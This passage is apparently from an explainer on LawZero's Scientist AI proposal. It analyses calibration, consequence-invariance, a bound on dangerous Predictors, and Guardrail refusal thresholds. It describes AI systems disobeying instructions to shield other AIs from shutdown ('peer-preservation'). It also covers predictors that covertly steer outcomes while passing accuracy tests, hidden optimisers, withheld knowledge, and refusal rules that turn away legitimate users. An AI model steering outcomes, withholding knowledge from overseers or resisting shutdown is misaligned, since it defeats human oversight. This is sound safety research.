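The model rewarded only for correct answers became much more accurate on familiar questions. Its calibration error there also fell, to 0.37, but that equals its share of wrong answers, as one would expect from a model that claimed near certainty every time. On the other datasets, its calibration got worse. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) explains that overconfidence is to be expected because a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise is not a proper scoring rule.

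The Brier penalty almost eliminated calibration error on familiar questions, with little loss of accuracy. This supports LawZero's view that honest probabilities depend on the training objective. But a calibration error of 0.21 remained on the other datasets, so calibration learned on questions with known answers may carry over only partly to other fields.

#### Why token probabilities are a poor substitute

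Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, argue against treating the probabilities a model gives to tokens as beliefs about the world, so these probabilities may not be a good substitute for the confidence a model states. Their example is a biased coin. Suppose it lands heads 70% of the time. A model trained to imitate text may give "heads" a probability of 0.8 because people write that word more often than "tails". A model trained to give the best single answer should give "heads" a probability of 1, because heads is always the better guess. Neither number is the chance of heads, even though both models could be working exactly as trained.

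Wagner and Abend conclude that a language model should state its probability explicitly, unless developers train a separate system to estimate probabilities. The Predictor would be such a system.

Damani and colleagues' results support the warning. When they used the average token probability of an answer as its confidence, the calibration error was 0.36 on familiar questions and 0.42 on the other datasets. Yet on familiar questions, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the best-calibrated model's stated confidences did. Token probabilities are therefore informative, but a token probability of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of being right.

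### Questions that nobody can score

A Brier score can be calculated only once the outcome is known, and for many important questions that will not happen in time, or at all. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking an AI forecaster whether a new project would help halve the rate of respiratory infections in the United States by 2040, to which the forecaster gave a 7% chance. Nobody can score that answer before 2040, and perhaps not even then, because the country does not routinely track colds across the population.

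Questions about causes pose a different problem because they depend on what would have happened otherwise. A government that introduces a carbon tax can measure emissions afterwards, but not what they would have been without the tax. Randomised drug trials get round this by comparing groups of patients, though they measure an average effect and cannot show what would have happened to a particular patient. A one-off policy has no comparison group of this kind.

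AI systems that score well on ordinary forecasts may do worse on such questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The test was about a year old when the article was written, and the Institute was preparing a new one.

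Bengio and colleagues class intentions as unobservable. A minister's letters may be evidence of why she supported a war, but they don't settle the matter. To deal with this, the formal paper makes the posterior itself the Predictor's target. Given the prior and the data, the statement "the posterior probability that she wanted the oil is below 0.3" is either true or false, even if nobody can ever confirm what she wanted. Users still can't check the Predictor's answer, because they can't calculate the posterior either.

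### Consistency checks

Users can still check whether the answers are consistent with each other. Suppose the Predictor gives 0.6 to "the minister wanted the oil" and 0.6 to "the minister did not want the oil". Exactly one of these is true, so the probabilities should add up to 1, and at least one answer must differ from the posterior by at least 0.1. Whichever statement is true, these answers are less accurate than answering 0.5 to both, because their Brier scores add up to 0.52 rather than 0.50.

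Bengio and colleagues also propose tests for cases where one statement implies another. If A implies B, then B should be at least as probable as A. For example, "An infection causes this disease" should be at least as probable as "A virus causes this disease".

Conditional answers can also be checked. If the chance of a crash is 0.10 when one party wins and 0.12 when it loses, the overall chance must lie between those figures. An answer of 0.20 would be wrong, and a user could tell before the election. The same check applies to the Explainer's intermediate statements. In the compound D example, they led to an answer of 0.27. If a direct estimate for the same query were 0.60, something would be wrong, but the check wouldn't identify which number to correct.

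Consistency checks might also catch a Predictor that misreads "X is true" as "people in this field accept X". If few people in the field accept either X or its negation, such a Predictor would give both a low probability, and the two would add up to less than 1.

Failing a consistency check is strong evidence that some of a Predictor's answers are wrong, but passing one is much weaker evidence that they are right. A Predictor that wrongly assigned a high probability to stress causing ulcers could still give perfectly consistent answers about stress, acid and infection. Consistency checks are therefore most useful for finding errors. Showing that consistent answers are also correct requires evidence from outside the system, such as biopsies in the case of ulcers.

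### Good answers to the wrong questions

Even perfect calibration doesn't show whether a question was worth asking. The hospital in 1975 could have received calibrated answers to a hundred questions about stress, acid and diet without asking about bacteria. The average Brier score for those answers would have been the same whether or not the missing question mattered.

Forecasting tests don't measure this either, because their designers choose the questions. Wang and colleagues deliberately chose events that many people follow, which is sensible for a benchmark but tends to exclude neglected problems. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Toby Shevlane, a cofounder of the forecasting company Mantic, says the most advanced models can now write their own questions and then assign the probabilities. The Brier score would measure only the accuracy of those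 probabilities.

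## Why the Predictor is expected to have no agenda of its own

An accurate forecaster may still have goals. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and has to predict how his team will do. He can make sure he is right by predicting a defeat and then playing badly. His prediction would earn a perfect Brier score, although he brought about the result himself. People act on the Predictor's answers, so it could in principle influence events in a similar way.

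LawZero argues that its training is very unlikely to produce a Predictor with an agenda of its own. LawZero identifies two sources of implicit agency in ordinary training, removes both, and then estimates how likely a dangerous Predictor is to arise by accident.

### Where implicit agency comes from

The first source is training to imitate human text, which can also lead a model to imitate the goals of the people who wrote it. In an April 2026 podcast interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the host Rob Wiblin was surprised that Bengio worried about this stage, since companies put so much effort into training agents to achieve goals later on. Bengio replied that both stages worried him. He pointed to "peer-preservation", in which AI systems disobey instructions in order to protect other AI systems from being shut down. He said it is hard to see what reward this would earn, but people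 do protect others like themselves.

This example is suggestive but not conclusive. Bengio wrote in a September 2026 post that agents trained to seek rewards will collaborate whenever their goals overlap, which might explain some peer-preservation without imitation.

The second source is the reward for answers that human raters like. The rewards stop when training ends, but the network continues to behave as if they were still coming. Raters can be flattered or deceived, so they may reward behaviour the developers did not intend. LawZero says that a system "cares" about the consequences of its outputs if those consequences influence the outputs. Training a model to please people makes it care in this minimal sense, which involves no feelings.

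Bengio conceded in the interview that nobody can guarantee that the companies' current methods will fail. He argues for an alternative because he considers even a 1% chance of disaster too high.

### Removing the reason to imitate

Contextualization, which records text as something a named source said, is meant to keep the Predictor from learning to imitate the people who wrote its training text. An ordinary model that reads a blackmailer's letter learns to write the next line. The Predictor has to estimate the probability that somebody wrote the letter, and the blackmailer's goals become part of the explanation. An existing language model would already have learned to imitate, so Bengio and colleagues do not plan to build the Predictor from one and suggest doing so only as an experiment.

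*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the 2025 proposal, objects that any model trained on human text will be able to play a malicious character. The Predictor would need to know how malicious people behave to predict them. Bengio and colleagues reply that predicting an agent is different from being one. A detective, for example, can work out where a burglar will strike next without wanting to steal anything.

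That reply is reasonable for factual questions, provided the Predictor distinguishes facts from claims as well as LawZero hopes. Contextualization removes the reason to imitate people, but the knowledge remains in the network, and a program could still use it to write the blackmailer's next letter one token at a time.

### What consequence-invariance forbids

LawZero addresses the second source with consequence-invariance, which means that no part of training may reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of the effects its answers have, or the effects anyone expects or wants them to have.

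LawZero may choose between versions of the Predictor only by how well they do on data it collected before training began. Suppose it trained ten versions, lent each to a different hospital, and kept the one whose hospital had the healthiest patients. This would break the rule, even if the intention was good. The winning version might be one that understated the chances of risky drugs, giving compound D a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.27, so that fewer patients took part in dangerous trials. LawZero also could not keep the version whose forecasts proved most accurate after release, because a version that made its own forecasts come true would have an advantage.

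The Predictor can still learn to predict consequences, including those of its own answers. For example, training may penalise it for wrongly predicting how a hospital will react to an answer, but not for giving an answer that leads to a bad reaction.

Fornasiere and colleagues think this is enough because training starts from a random network and moves it towards the posterior, and neither has coherent goals. A random network lacks them because a persistent goal requires many coordinated choices. The network could still acquire a goal during training, but the rule is meant to ensure that nothing in training rewards it for doing so.

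#### The mathematical version

Bengio and colleagues also define the property mathematically, using a relabelling that swaps possible futures of equal prior probability and leaves the past unchanged. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if it gives every statement the same probability as its relabelled counterpart. A Predictor that favoured one future over an equally probable one would fail this test. Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior is consequence-invariant.

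An untrained network would almost certainly fail the requirement because its random errors are lopsided. The design therefore applies the requirement to the training process, which must treat a Predictor and its relabelled version alike at every step.

The paper illustrates the definition with a random walk. A marker moves along a number line, one step to the left or right at a time, and the Predictor forecasts the chance that the next step goes right. The released forecast then sets that chance, so a forecast of 0.6 gives the marker a 60% chance of going right. This holds for forecasts from 0.25 to 0.75, and a forecast outside that range has the same effect as the nearer limit.

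A Predictor that favoured position +5 could forecast 0.75 whenever the marker was to the left of +5 and 0.25 whenever it was to the right. The marker would drift to +5 and stay near it. Every forecast would be correct, so no accuracy test could detect the steering.

Consequence-invariance does exclude this Predictor. In the example, the prior treats left and right alike, so one permitted relabelling swaps them. Call the forecast for a step to the right, minus 0.5, the pull b(z) at position z. A consequence-invariant Predictor must satisfy

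b(−z) = −b(z)

For instance, the pull at −3 must be as strong as the pull at +3 but in the opposite direction, and there can be no pull at zero. The Predictor that favours +5 breaks this rule because its pull is +0.25 at both −3 and +3.

The rule still allows some steering. A Predictor may pull the marker towards +5 when the marker is on the right, as long as it pulls equally hard towards −5 when the marker is on the left. Starting from zero, the marker would be equally likely to end up on either side. But if it started at +3, a pull of 0.25 would give it a 97% chance of reaching +5 before returning to zero. So the Predictor can bring the marker to +5 from nearby, but not from everywhere.

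Bengio and colleagues state two limits. First, zero is its own mirror image, so a Predictor can pull the marker towards zero from both sides and still satisfy the rule. Second, the protection depends on how many equally probable alternatives an outcome has and whether the system's language can express them, which the paper does not analyse. In another example, the marker moves around a ring from a random starting point. No position on the ring is special, so a consequence-invariant Predictor cannot favour any of them.

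Most real outcomes can't simply be swapped like positions on a ring. A company either shuts down its AI system or leaves it running, and the two choices lead to very different futures. The mathematical definition may therefore barely apply to the cases people fear most, so the argument relies more on the plain rule against rewarding consequences. Bengio and colleagues say that the relationship between the two versions still needs study, and that the mathematical one is hard to check from a system's answers.

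### A bound on dangerous Predictors

Even if training never rewards a harmful goal, it might produce one by chance. Bengio and colleagues try to bound the probability of this.

They begin with a harm that the designers have named. A Predictor is dangerous if its answers, after passing the Guardrail's check, would raise the odds of that harm by more than a set limit, compared with giving no answers at all. The posterior supplies the probabilities for this comparison. They then group all possible Predictors by their loss, the number that training tries to reduce, which here measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the posterior. Predictors with about the same loss belong to the same loss band. The bound uses two quantities:

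- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any loss band before training, when the networks are random.
- C_bad is the most by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band.

The theorem says that, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

An invented example with three bands shows how this works. Suppose these are the worst figures that occur at any point in training.

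| Loss band | Dangerous before training, per million | Dangerous after training, per million | Chance that training ends in this band |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 2 | 10% |
| Medium | 4 | 12 | 30% |
| Low | 2 | 20 | 60% |

R_shell is 4 per million, from the medium band, and C_bad is 10, from the low band, so the bound is 40 per million. The actual probability is 15.8 per million, which is the average of the "after training" figures weighted by the last column.

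The proof follows the same steps. The probability of a dangerous Predictor is the sum, over all bands, of the chance of landing in a band times the dangerous share of that band. No share can exceed C_bad × R_shell, and the chances of landing in the bands add up to 1, so the probability is also at most C_bad × R_shell.

#### Why dangerous Predictors should be rare

The bound is useful only if R_shell is tiny. Bengio and colleagues argue that it is, because they consider only harms that no single mistake is likely to cause. They describe a mental-health chatbot whose replies the Predictor checks for safety. To cause severe harm to 100 initially healthy users, the chatbot might have to influence each of them gradually, over perhaps 100 important replies. The Predictor would have to judge all 10,000 of these replies safe when they were not. If 1% of the Predictors in a loss band made any given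 error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be

0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

Bengio and colleagues warn that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. A neural network's errors on similar questions tend to be correlated, so a Predictor that underestimated the danger of slow, flattering influence might misjudge most of the 10,000 replies for that one reason. The same calculation would give a probability of 1 in 10 billion if the errors amounted to five independent ones, and 1 in 100 if they all had a single cause.

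The paper's appendix allows for this by counting the effective number of independent errors. It also acknowledges that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if the relevant errors barely affected the loss. Nobody has yet estimated the number of independent errors, or how much they affect the loss, for a real harm.

#### Why training should not seek them out

C_bad also has to be small enough, and the rarity of dangerous Predictors does not guarantee this. Networks that forecast well are also extremely rare among random networks, yet training routinely finds them because reducing the loss leads to them. The argument therefore depends on the loss containing no clues that lead to dangerous Predictors.

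According to Bengio and colleagues, consequence-invariance removes the obvious clue to which Predictors are dangerous, because the effects of a Predictor's answers never enter its training. Any remaining clue would have to be accidental. For example, the shortcuts that make a network efficient might happen to give it a blind spot about gradual harm. They suggest testing for such accidents by checking whether, among Predictors with equal loss, information available during training can identify the dangerous ones. One example of such information is the direction in which the network is changing. If the dangerous Predictors can be identified this way, C_bad may be large.

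### How much the bound proves

As stated in the paper, the theorem follows by simple algebra if we assume its main requirement, a limit on how much training multiplies the dangerous share. If C_bad were as large as 1/R_shell, the theorem's upper bound on the probability would be 1, which is no constraint. So the safety case depends on the informal reasons for thinking C_bad and R_shell are both small.

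Nobody can compute either of them in practice. Bengio and colleagues propose that researchers train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not confirm it. The low-loss bands matter most and are the hardest to sample, because random networks almost never have a low loss. The paper suggests using methods from statistical physics that estimate how common rare states are. Stricter safety limits tend to increase R_shell, because they make more Predictors count as dangerous.

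The paper also gives a simpler result that does not depend on the limit on C_bad. With unlimited computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so it becomes as safe as the posterior would be with the same checks. But this result offers no protection during training, or for any Predictor that LawZero could build.

Outside criticism so far seems to have focused on earlier parts of the programme. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, another forum post, examines an earlier result from Bengio's group on estimating the probability of harm. It argues that the guarantee assumes an adequate model of the world, which is much of what a guarantee ought to provide, and that the 2025 argument for a system without goals has the same structure. A similar objection applies to the new bound, which measures danger using the posterior's estimates. If the data contain no sign of some hazard, a Predictor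 that causes it can still count as safe. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not settle whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards.

#### Beliefs that never reach the answers

Another objection comes from eliciting latent knowledge, a problem that Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described and named in 2021. Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault with a camera. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the AI may work out that the diamond is gone but still report that it is there, because people trained it on reports that relied on the camera. A system's answers can therefore look honest without reflecting what it has worked out internally.

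Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor assigns probabilities to unobserved facts in the same language it uses for observed ones, so people can ask about the diamond itself as well as the picture of it. The Explainer's intermediate statements provide a further check, because a false but plausible explanation would tend to make their probabilities inconsistent, and training penalises inconsistency.

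They concede that this is only a partial solution, because a network may contain information that no sentence expresses. In his talk on the research programme, Bengio said that such a system might withhold knowledge but would not lie. That might be good enough for a chemist, but it is less reassuring for a safety check, which can fail because of what the system leaves out.

The most worrying version is a hidden optimiser, a process inside the network that pursues its own goal while the network gives mostly accurate answers. Bengio and colleagues argue that it would either show up in the explanations or have to make many coordinated errors about harm. They rely on the bound to show that the second possibility is improbable. Their argument is therefore only as strong as the case for small R_shell and C_bad, and it adds no independent support for that case.

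LawZero (2026) calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions and says it is not an absolute guarantee. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper on safeguards for whole AI systems, likewise treats the Predictor's design as something to combine with independent verification and controls on how people use the system.

### Harms outside the bound

The bound covers only hidden goals in the Predictor, not misuse or honest mistakes. It assumes that nobody has chosen the prior or the data to make the posterior itself lead people towards harm. It applies to a single Predictor, so several interacting ones would need a separate argument.

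Accurate answers can also cause harm. The LessWrong post on the 2025 proposal gives the example of someone asking how to cure cancer. A truthful answer might involve building an AI agent to do the work, and following it would bring back the danger that Scientist AI is meant to avoid. LawZero would have the system withhold answers likely to cause a specified harm. But *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues on mathematical grounds that such a filter cannot reliably block every harmful request to a model more powerful than the filter.

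Harm can also build up over many answers. If each of 1,000 answers raised the odds of a harm by 1%, together they could multiply the odds by about 21,000. The paper therefore needs a separate assumption that the posterior's answers, after passing the Guardrail's check, are acceptably safe as a whole. Bengio and colleagues say this must be checked or assumed for each harm and each way of using the system.

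The bound also does little to protect a research agenda, because a single error could change it. A trial was worth running only if the probability was above 0.1, so the hospital would have dropped compound D if the Predictor had given it 0.08 instead of 0.27. If the designers named dropping D as the harm, the theorem would still hold, but R_shell would no longer be tiny, because many Predictors would make that error by chance. Consequence-invariance gives some reason to expect that such errors would not consistently favour one line of research. But they could still do so without the Predictor having a goal, for instance if one field has more data than another.

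## What is withheld, and answers that make themselves true

Before the Predictor's estimate reaches the person who asked for it, the Scaffold, the program code around the Predictor, decides whether the answer is safe to release. If releasing the answer would change the chance of the event it describes, the Scaffold also has to decide which number to release. Both decisions take the effects of answers into account. Consequence-invariance keeps those effects out of training but allows the Scaffold to consider them under rules that people can read.

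### The rule for refusing

LawZero illustrates refusal with a user who asks whether three steps, X, Y and Z, will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates the chance at 55%. Acting as the Guardrail, it then estimates a 30% chance of a harm named by the designers if the user receives that number, so the user gets "noprediction" instead of a probability.

A 30% risk means little on its own, because the harm might happen anyway. The Guardrail therefore also estimates the chance of harm if the system releases nothing. Suppose that chance is 0.1% in the toxin example.

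The Scaffold compares the two risks as log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds, or logit, are the natural logarithm of the odds. If H is the harm, q the answer and c what the Guardrail knows about the situation, then

rise = logit Q(H | c, do(release q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(release nothing))

The Scaffold withholds the answer if the rise is at least α, a threshold the designers set. In the toxin example, the log-odds of harm are −0.85 with the answer and −6.91 without it. The rise is about 6.1, which means the answer would multiply the odds of harm by more than 400. The table compares this case with three others, using two possible thresholds.

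| Chance of harm if withheld | Chance of harm if released | Rise in log-odds | Decision at α = 0.1 | Decision at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30% | 6.06 | Withhold | Withhold |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.41 | Withhold | Release |
| 29% | 30% | 0.05 | Release | Release |
| 50% | 52% | 0.08 | Release | Release |

An answer with a 30% risk of harm can therefore pass if the risk would have been 29% anyway. Using log-odds also makes the rule stricter about rare harms than about likely ones. Going from 0.1% to 0.2% raises the log-odds by 0.69, while going from 50% to 50.1% raises them by only 0.004. At α = 0.1, a single answer could raise the chance of a harm from 50% to almost 52.5%, which few people would call a small effect if the harm were a war.

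### Who decides what the system may answer

The designers choose both H and α, so they decide which questions the system can answer. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of H a normative decision that people should make, and don't attempt it themselves. They concede that a definition of harm that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI systems with what people intend. They think an imperfect definition is enough here because H guides the Guardrail's checks and never becomes a goal for the Predictor.

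One of their examples of a harm is the system giving a single actor more than a set amount of economic, computational or political resources. If the designers set the limit low, the system might have to refuse a company that asks which of its products will sell best. If they set it high, the system could go on helping the company until it dominated its market.

Vague definitions tend to produce refusals. Suppose H includes the term "serious accidents", and there is a 50% chance that small fires count. Without an answer to a chemist's question, the chance of H is 0.1% on either reading. With the answer, it rises to 0.5% if small fires count and stays at 0.1% if they don't. The average is 0.3%, a rise of about 1.1 on a natural-log scale, so the Scaffold withholds the answer at either threshold in the table.

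The choice of α matters just as much. A virologist might ask whether a mutation helps a virus spread, and the answer might raise the chance of a harmful release from 0.1% to 0.15%. The system would answer her at α = 0.5 but not at α = 0.1. A botanist might never be refused at either setting, so a laboratory that relied on the system would have some reason to prefer botany. At α = 0, the system would answer nobody, because even a harmless answer's rise of 0 meets the threshold.

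Bengio and colleagues recommend setting α low enough to allow for errors in the Guardrail's estimates. If an estimated rise could be 0.04 too low, designers who wanted to keep true rises below 0.1 would set α at 0.06. Bengio and colleagues also suggest building a separate estimator of this error, so that the threshold could adapt to each case.

#### When silence is not safe

The rule assumes withholding an answer is the cautious choice. That is reasonable when someone asks for a toxin recipe, but less so when a nurse needs to know at once whether two drugs interact. If H covers only deliberate poisoning, the rule counts the small risk of helping a poisoner but ignores the danger to the patient if the nurse gets no answer. Bengio and colleagues say the threshold needs separate analysis where withholding carries its own risks.

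A refusal can also give information away. If the three steps had only a 1% chance of producing the toxin, releasing that number might add very little risk, and the Scaffold would release it. A user who tried many recipes would then get low numbers for those that fail and "noprediction" for those that work. A revealing refusal also makes the rule more lenient, because it raises the risk of releasing nothing, so releasing the number adds less risk by comparison. The designers could stop the leak by refusing every question about toxins, but they would then turn away more honest users.

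### Small rises that add up

The Guardrail checks one answer at a time. Its information about the situation can include the user's earlier queries, though this is optional in the formal paper. Including them helps if somebody splits a toxin recipe into ten innocent-looking questions, because the Guardrail can then detect that the tenth answer would complete the recipe.

Slow changes have no such final step. Let H be "people no longer choose their research priorities", which the designers might define as nine in ten public grants going to whatever project the system ranks first. No single answer could cause H, but each useful answer may make a laboratory slightly more willing to rely on the next. Suppose the chance of H is 0.1% if the system never answers, and each answer adds 0.001 to the log-odds.

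| Answers released | Total rise in log-odds | Chance of H |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1001% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 13% |
| 7,000 | 7 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 96% |

No answer comes near a threshold of 0.1, yet H is almost certain by the end. Showing the Guardrail the full history would not help, because the rule applies only to what the next answer would add. After 7,000 answers, the history would show that the chance of H was 52%, but the next answer would still add only 0.001.

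Real effects would not simply add up. Two answers that influence a laboratory in the same way may have a smaller combined effect than the sum of their separate effects, and some answers may strengthen people's confidence in their own judgement. Even so, limiting the effect of each answer does not by itself limit their total effect.

Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second threshold, A_safe, which is the limit beyond which a Predictor counts as dangerous. It applies to

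total rise = logit P_n(H | do(answer under the Guardrail's rule)) − logit P_n(H | do(never answer))

The safety case assumes that the posterior's own total stays within A_safe. In the example above, the total is 10, so the assumption would fail for any reasonable A_safe.

They suggest treating A_safe as a budget. If A_safe is 0.5 and the system will give 10,000 answers, each answer may use 0.00005. Every answer in the example would exceed its share. A running budget would instead allow the first 500 answers and refuse the rest. With either budget, designers would have to establish how the rises from individual answers combine into a total for each use. The formal paper also mentions resetting the budget after each episode of use, but leaves the details to later work. A reset might suit a harm confined to one conversation, but it would miss one that builds up over thousands of conversations.

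Budgets also require extremely precise estimates. The difference between 0.1% and 0.1001% is one in a million, whereas even GPT-6 Astra's forecasts were off by several percentage points on average. The same Predictor makes both estimates, so some errors would cancel, but they would have to cancel almost completely.

The designers could instead ask the Predictor how likely H is after a year of answers under the Guardrail's rule, and how likely it is if the system never answers. This would avoid adding up tiny rises. But the estimate would come from the system whose influence is in doubt, and nobody could check it before the year was over.

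### Forecasts that change what they predict

An answer that passes the Guardrail may still affect whether it comes true. Social scientists have studied this problem for about a century. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) reports that Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because people's reactions to a public forecast can make it wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that some forecasts can remain correct even after people react to them. Researchers now call a forecast performative if it influences its own outcome.

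Bengio and colleagues express the requirement for such a forecast as

q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

The released number q must equal the probability that the Predictor assigns to y once q is public. The do(…) notation matters here because a published forecast is also evidence. Someone who saw the system release 0.9 could infer that there were good grounds for that number and raise their own estimate. Under do(release 0.9), the Predictor's estimate must exclude that inference and reflect only what publication would cause. Bengio and colleagues suggest teaching it this distinction by creating small situations in which a forecast changes its own outcome and adding the results to the training data.

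Suppose a research funder asks about the statement "Field A will produce a major result by 2032". If the published forecast is above 0.5, the field attracts funding and the statement has a 0.9 probability of being true. Otherwise, the field stays underfunded and the probability is 0.1. The Scaffold could try different forecasts to find one that matches the probability it would produce.

| Number released | Does funding follow? | Probability once released | Consistent? |
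|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | No | 0.1 | Yes |
| 0.4 | No | 0.1 | No |
| 0.7 | Yes | 0.9 | No |
| 0.9 | Yes | 0.9 | Yes |

The answers 0.1 and 0.9 are both honest and equally accurate. Over many such cases, each would match the actual frequencies, and each has an expected Brier score of 0.09. More evidence about field A would not help choose between them, because the Predictor can already predict accurately how the field will do with and without the money. Yet the funder will support the field after one answer and not after the other.

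The sharp cut-off at 0.5 is a simplification, but real institutions use similar cut-offs. Perdomo notes that school counsellors often give extra attention to students whose predicted chances fall below a fixed level.

### Choosing between consistent answers

According to Bengio and colleagues, the ambiguity does not affect the Predictor, which gives one probability for each number that the Scaffold might release. The Scaffold chooses among consistent answers, and they require it to use explicit, audited criteria. These can include performance on data collected before release, how closely a number satisfies the consistency condition, and the predicted chance of a named harm. People can read these criteria and object to them, which they could not do with a hidden tendency in a neural network.

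But these criteria don't settle the case of field A. Both answers satisfy the condition exactly, the past data favour neither, and neither necessarily makes any named harm more likely, so somebody has to add another rule. "Release the highest consistent number" would send money to every field that could benefit from a good forecast. "Release the number closest to what would happen without a forecast" would give 0.1 and keep funding as it is.

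The rule matters even more if the money can fund only one of two similar fields. Forecasts of 0.9 for field A and 0.1 for field B would then be consistent, and so would the reverse. A program that processed the fields in alphabetical order would send the money to A. Auditors could discover this rule, but they could not replace it with a neutral one, because any rule that picks one pair of forecasts favours one of the fields.

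*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which predicted harm is a better guide. A newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If readers react as the paper assumes, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each match the probability of a run once published. If the designers had named a bank run as the harm, the Scaffold would release 0.1, and few people would object.

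#### Why accuracy is a poor tie-breaker

Choosing the consistent answer with the best expected accuracy does not always single out one answer. In the bank example, the expected Brier score is 0.09 for a forecast of 0.1, 0.24 for 0.6 and 0.09 for 0.9. Lower scores are better, so this rule would exclude 0.6 but would not decide between a safe bank and a probable run.

In other cases the rule would do harm. Suppose funding gave field A a 0.6 chance of a major result instead of 0.9. The expected score would be 0.24 with funding and 0.09 without it. The rule would pick the lower score, release 0.1 and leave the field without funding, because the field's failure would be easier to predict than its success.

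Rewarding forecasters for their accuracy after release creates a further problem, because the Brier score discourages exaggeration only when the forecast can't affect the outcome. Suppose that releasing a forecast of q makes the probability of the event 0.3 + 0.5q. The only forecast that matches the resulting probability is 0.6, which has an expected Brier score of 0.24. If the forecaster releases 1 instead, the probability becomes 0.8 and her expected score improves to 0.20 (lower is better). She does better by claiming to be certain, even though she will be wrong one time in five.

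Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases like this. They also simulated 948 random ways forecasts might affect the probabilities of five outcomes. On average, the straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast's five probabilities and the resulting ones was 0.10. Consequence-invariance keeps this incentive out of the Predictor's training, but the Scaffold's designers would also have to keep it out of the Scaffold's rules.

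Oesterheld and colleagues also consider procedures that do not optimise the choice of answer. One starts with a guess, works out the probability that would result from releasing it, takes that probability as the next guess, and repeats. In the bank example, a first guess of 0.5 leads down to 0.1, while a first guess of 0.7 leads up to 0.9. They think this could be safer because the procedure pursues no goal in choosing between answers. But the bank's chance of failing would then depend on an arbitrary first guess.

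### When no answer is consistent

Publishing a forecast can make it wrong. Suppose a government builds up grain reserves only if the published chance of a shortage is above 0.5, and the reserves cut the chance from 0.8 to 0.2. No published forecast can match the resulting chance, since any forecast above 0.5 lowers it to 0.2 and any other forecast leaves it at 0.8.

Bengio and colleagues say that the Scaffold can then release a number that comes close to satisfying the condition. With two decimal places, the closest is 0.50, which would make the probability of a shortage 0.8, a difference of 0.30. The next closest is 0.51, which would prompt the government to act and make the probability 0.2, a difference of 0.31. The Scaffold would therefore release 0.50, and the country would probably go short of grain, even though 0.51 would have been almost as accurate. The designers could prevent this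 by naming a shortage as a harm, but they would have to think of it beforehand.

Another option is to choose the forecast at random. Perdomo proves that a forecaster allowed to randomize can always achieve calibration to any chosen precision, however people react. In the grain example, the Scaffold could release 0.50 half the time and 0.51 the other half. The average forecast would be 0.505, and shortages would follow 50% of the time. The forecasts would look well calibrated but would be nearly useless for predicting a shortage.

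Perdomo argues with an example that calibration is the wrong goal for such forecasts. In the example, releasing a forecast of 0.5 or less makes the event's probability 0.01 higher than the forecast, and releasing a forecast above 0.5 makes it 0.01 lower. A forecaster can be calibrated by switching at random between 0.5 and a number just above it, but the expected squared error is then about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. A forecast of 0 or 1 would have an error of only 0.01, because the event would then almost never or almost always happen. He concludes that a good forecaster has to steer events as well as predict them.

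LawZero designed the Predictor's training to avoid rewarding this. Perdomo's point is strongest in fields such as health and education, where people make forecasts to improve the outcome. But the example also gives a reason for LawZero's caution, because forecasts of 0 and 1 are equally accurate in it, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either, even if the event is an epidemic.

The two approaches also differ in where their information about people's reactions comes from. Perdomo's method involves publishing forecasts, observing what happens and adjusting. Consequence-invariance rules out this kind of feedback during training, so the Predictor has to infer from past records how people will react. A single event, such as a major result in field A by 2032, would provide no repeated trials to learn from anyway.

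### Asking about each choice separately

The funder can often avoid the problem by changing the question. She can ask for the probability of a major result given do(double field A's budget), and again given do(leave the budget unchanged), and get 0.9 and 0.1. Because each question fixes the budget, publishing the answers doesn't change whether they are correct, as long as a forecast affects only the budget. She sees both numbers and decides whether the field is worth the money, so the Scaffold doesn't have to choose between answers.

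This works only for reactions she foresees. A forecast might also attract students or private investors, and then her two answers would again depend partly on what the system released. Oesterheld and colleagues mention earlier proposals to have an oracle describe a world that its answer cannot influence. For example, one could ask for the chance of a grain shortage if nobody reads the forecast, which is 0.8. That is a useful warning if it is clearly labeled, but a poor forecast of what will happen after the government reads it.

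The funder also has to realise that she should ask two questions. If she asks only whether field A will produce a major result by 2032, she will get either 0.1 or 0.9, depending on the Scaffold's rule. Because the criteria must be explicit and audited, an auditor could find out why she got that number. But she would not learn from the criteria alone that the other number was equally consistent, so the Scaffold should report every consistent answer it finds.

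## Asking the system which questions to ask

A funder who asks about field A twice, once with a doubled budget and once without, already knows a good deal about what to ask, but many users will know less. For example, a hospital with forty ideas for a study and money for only one may want Scientist AI to identify which question matters most.

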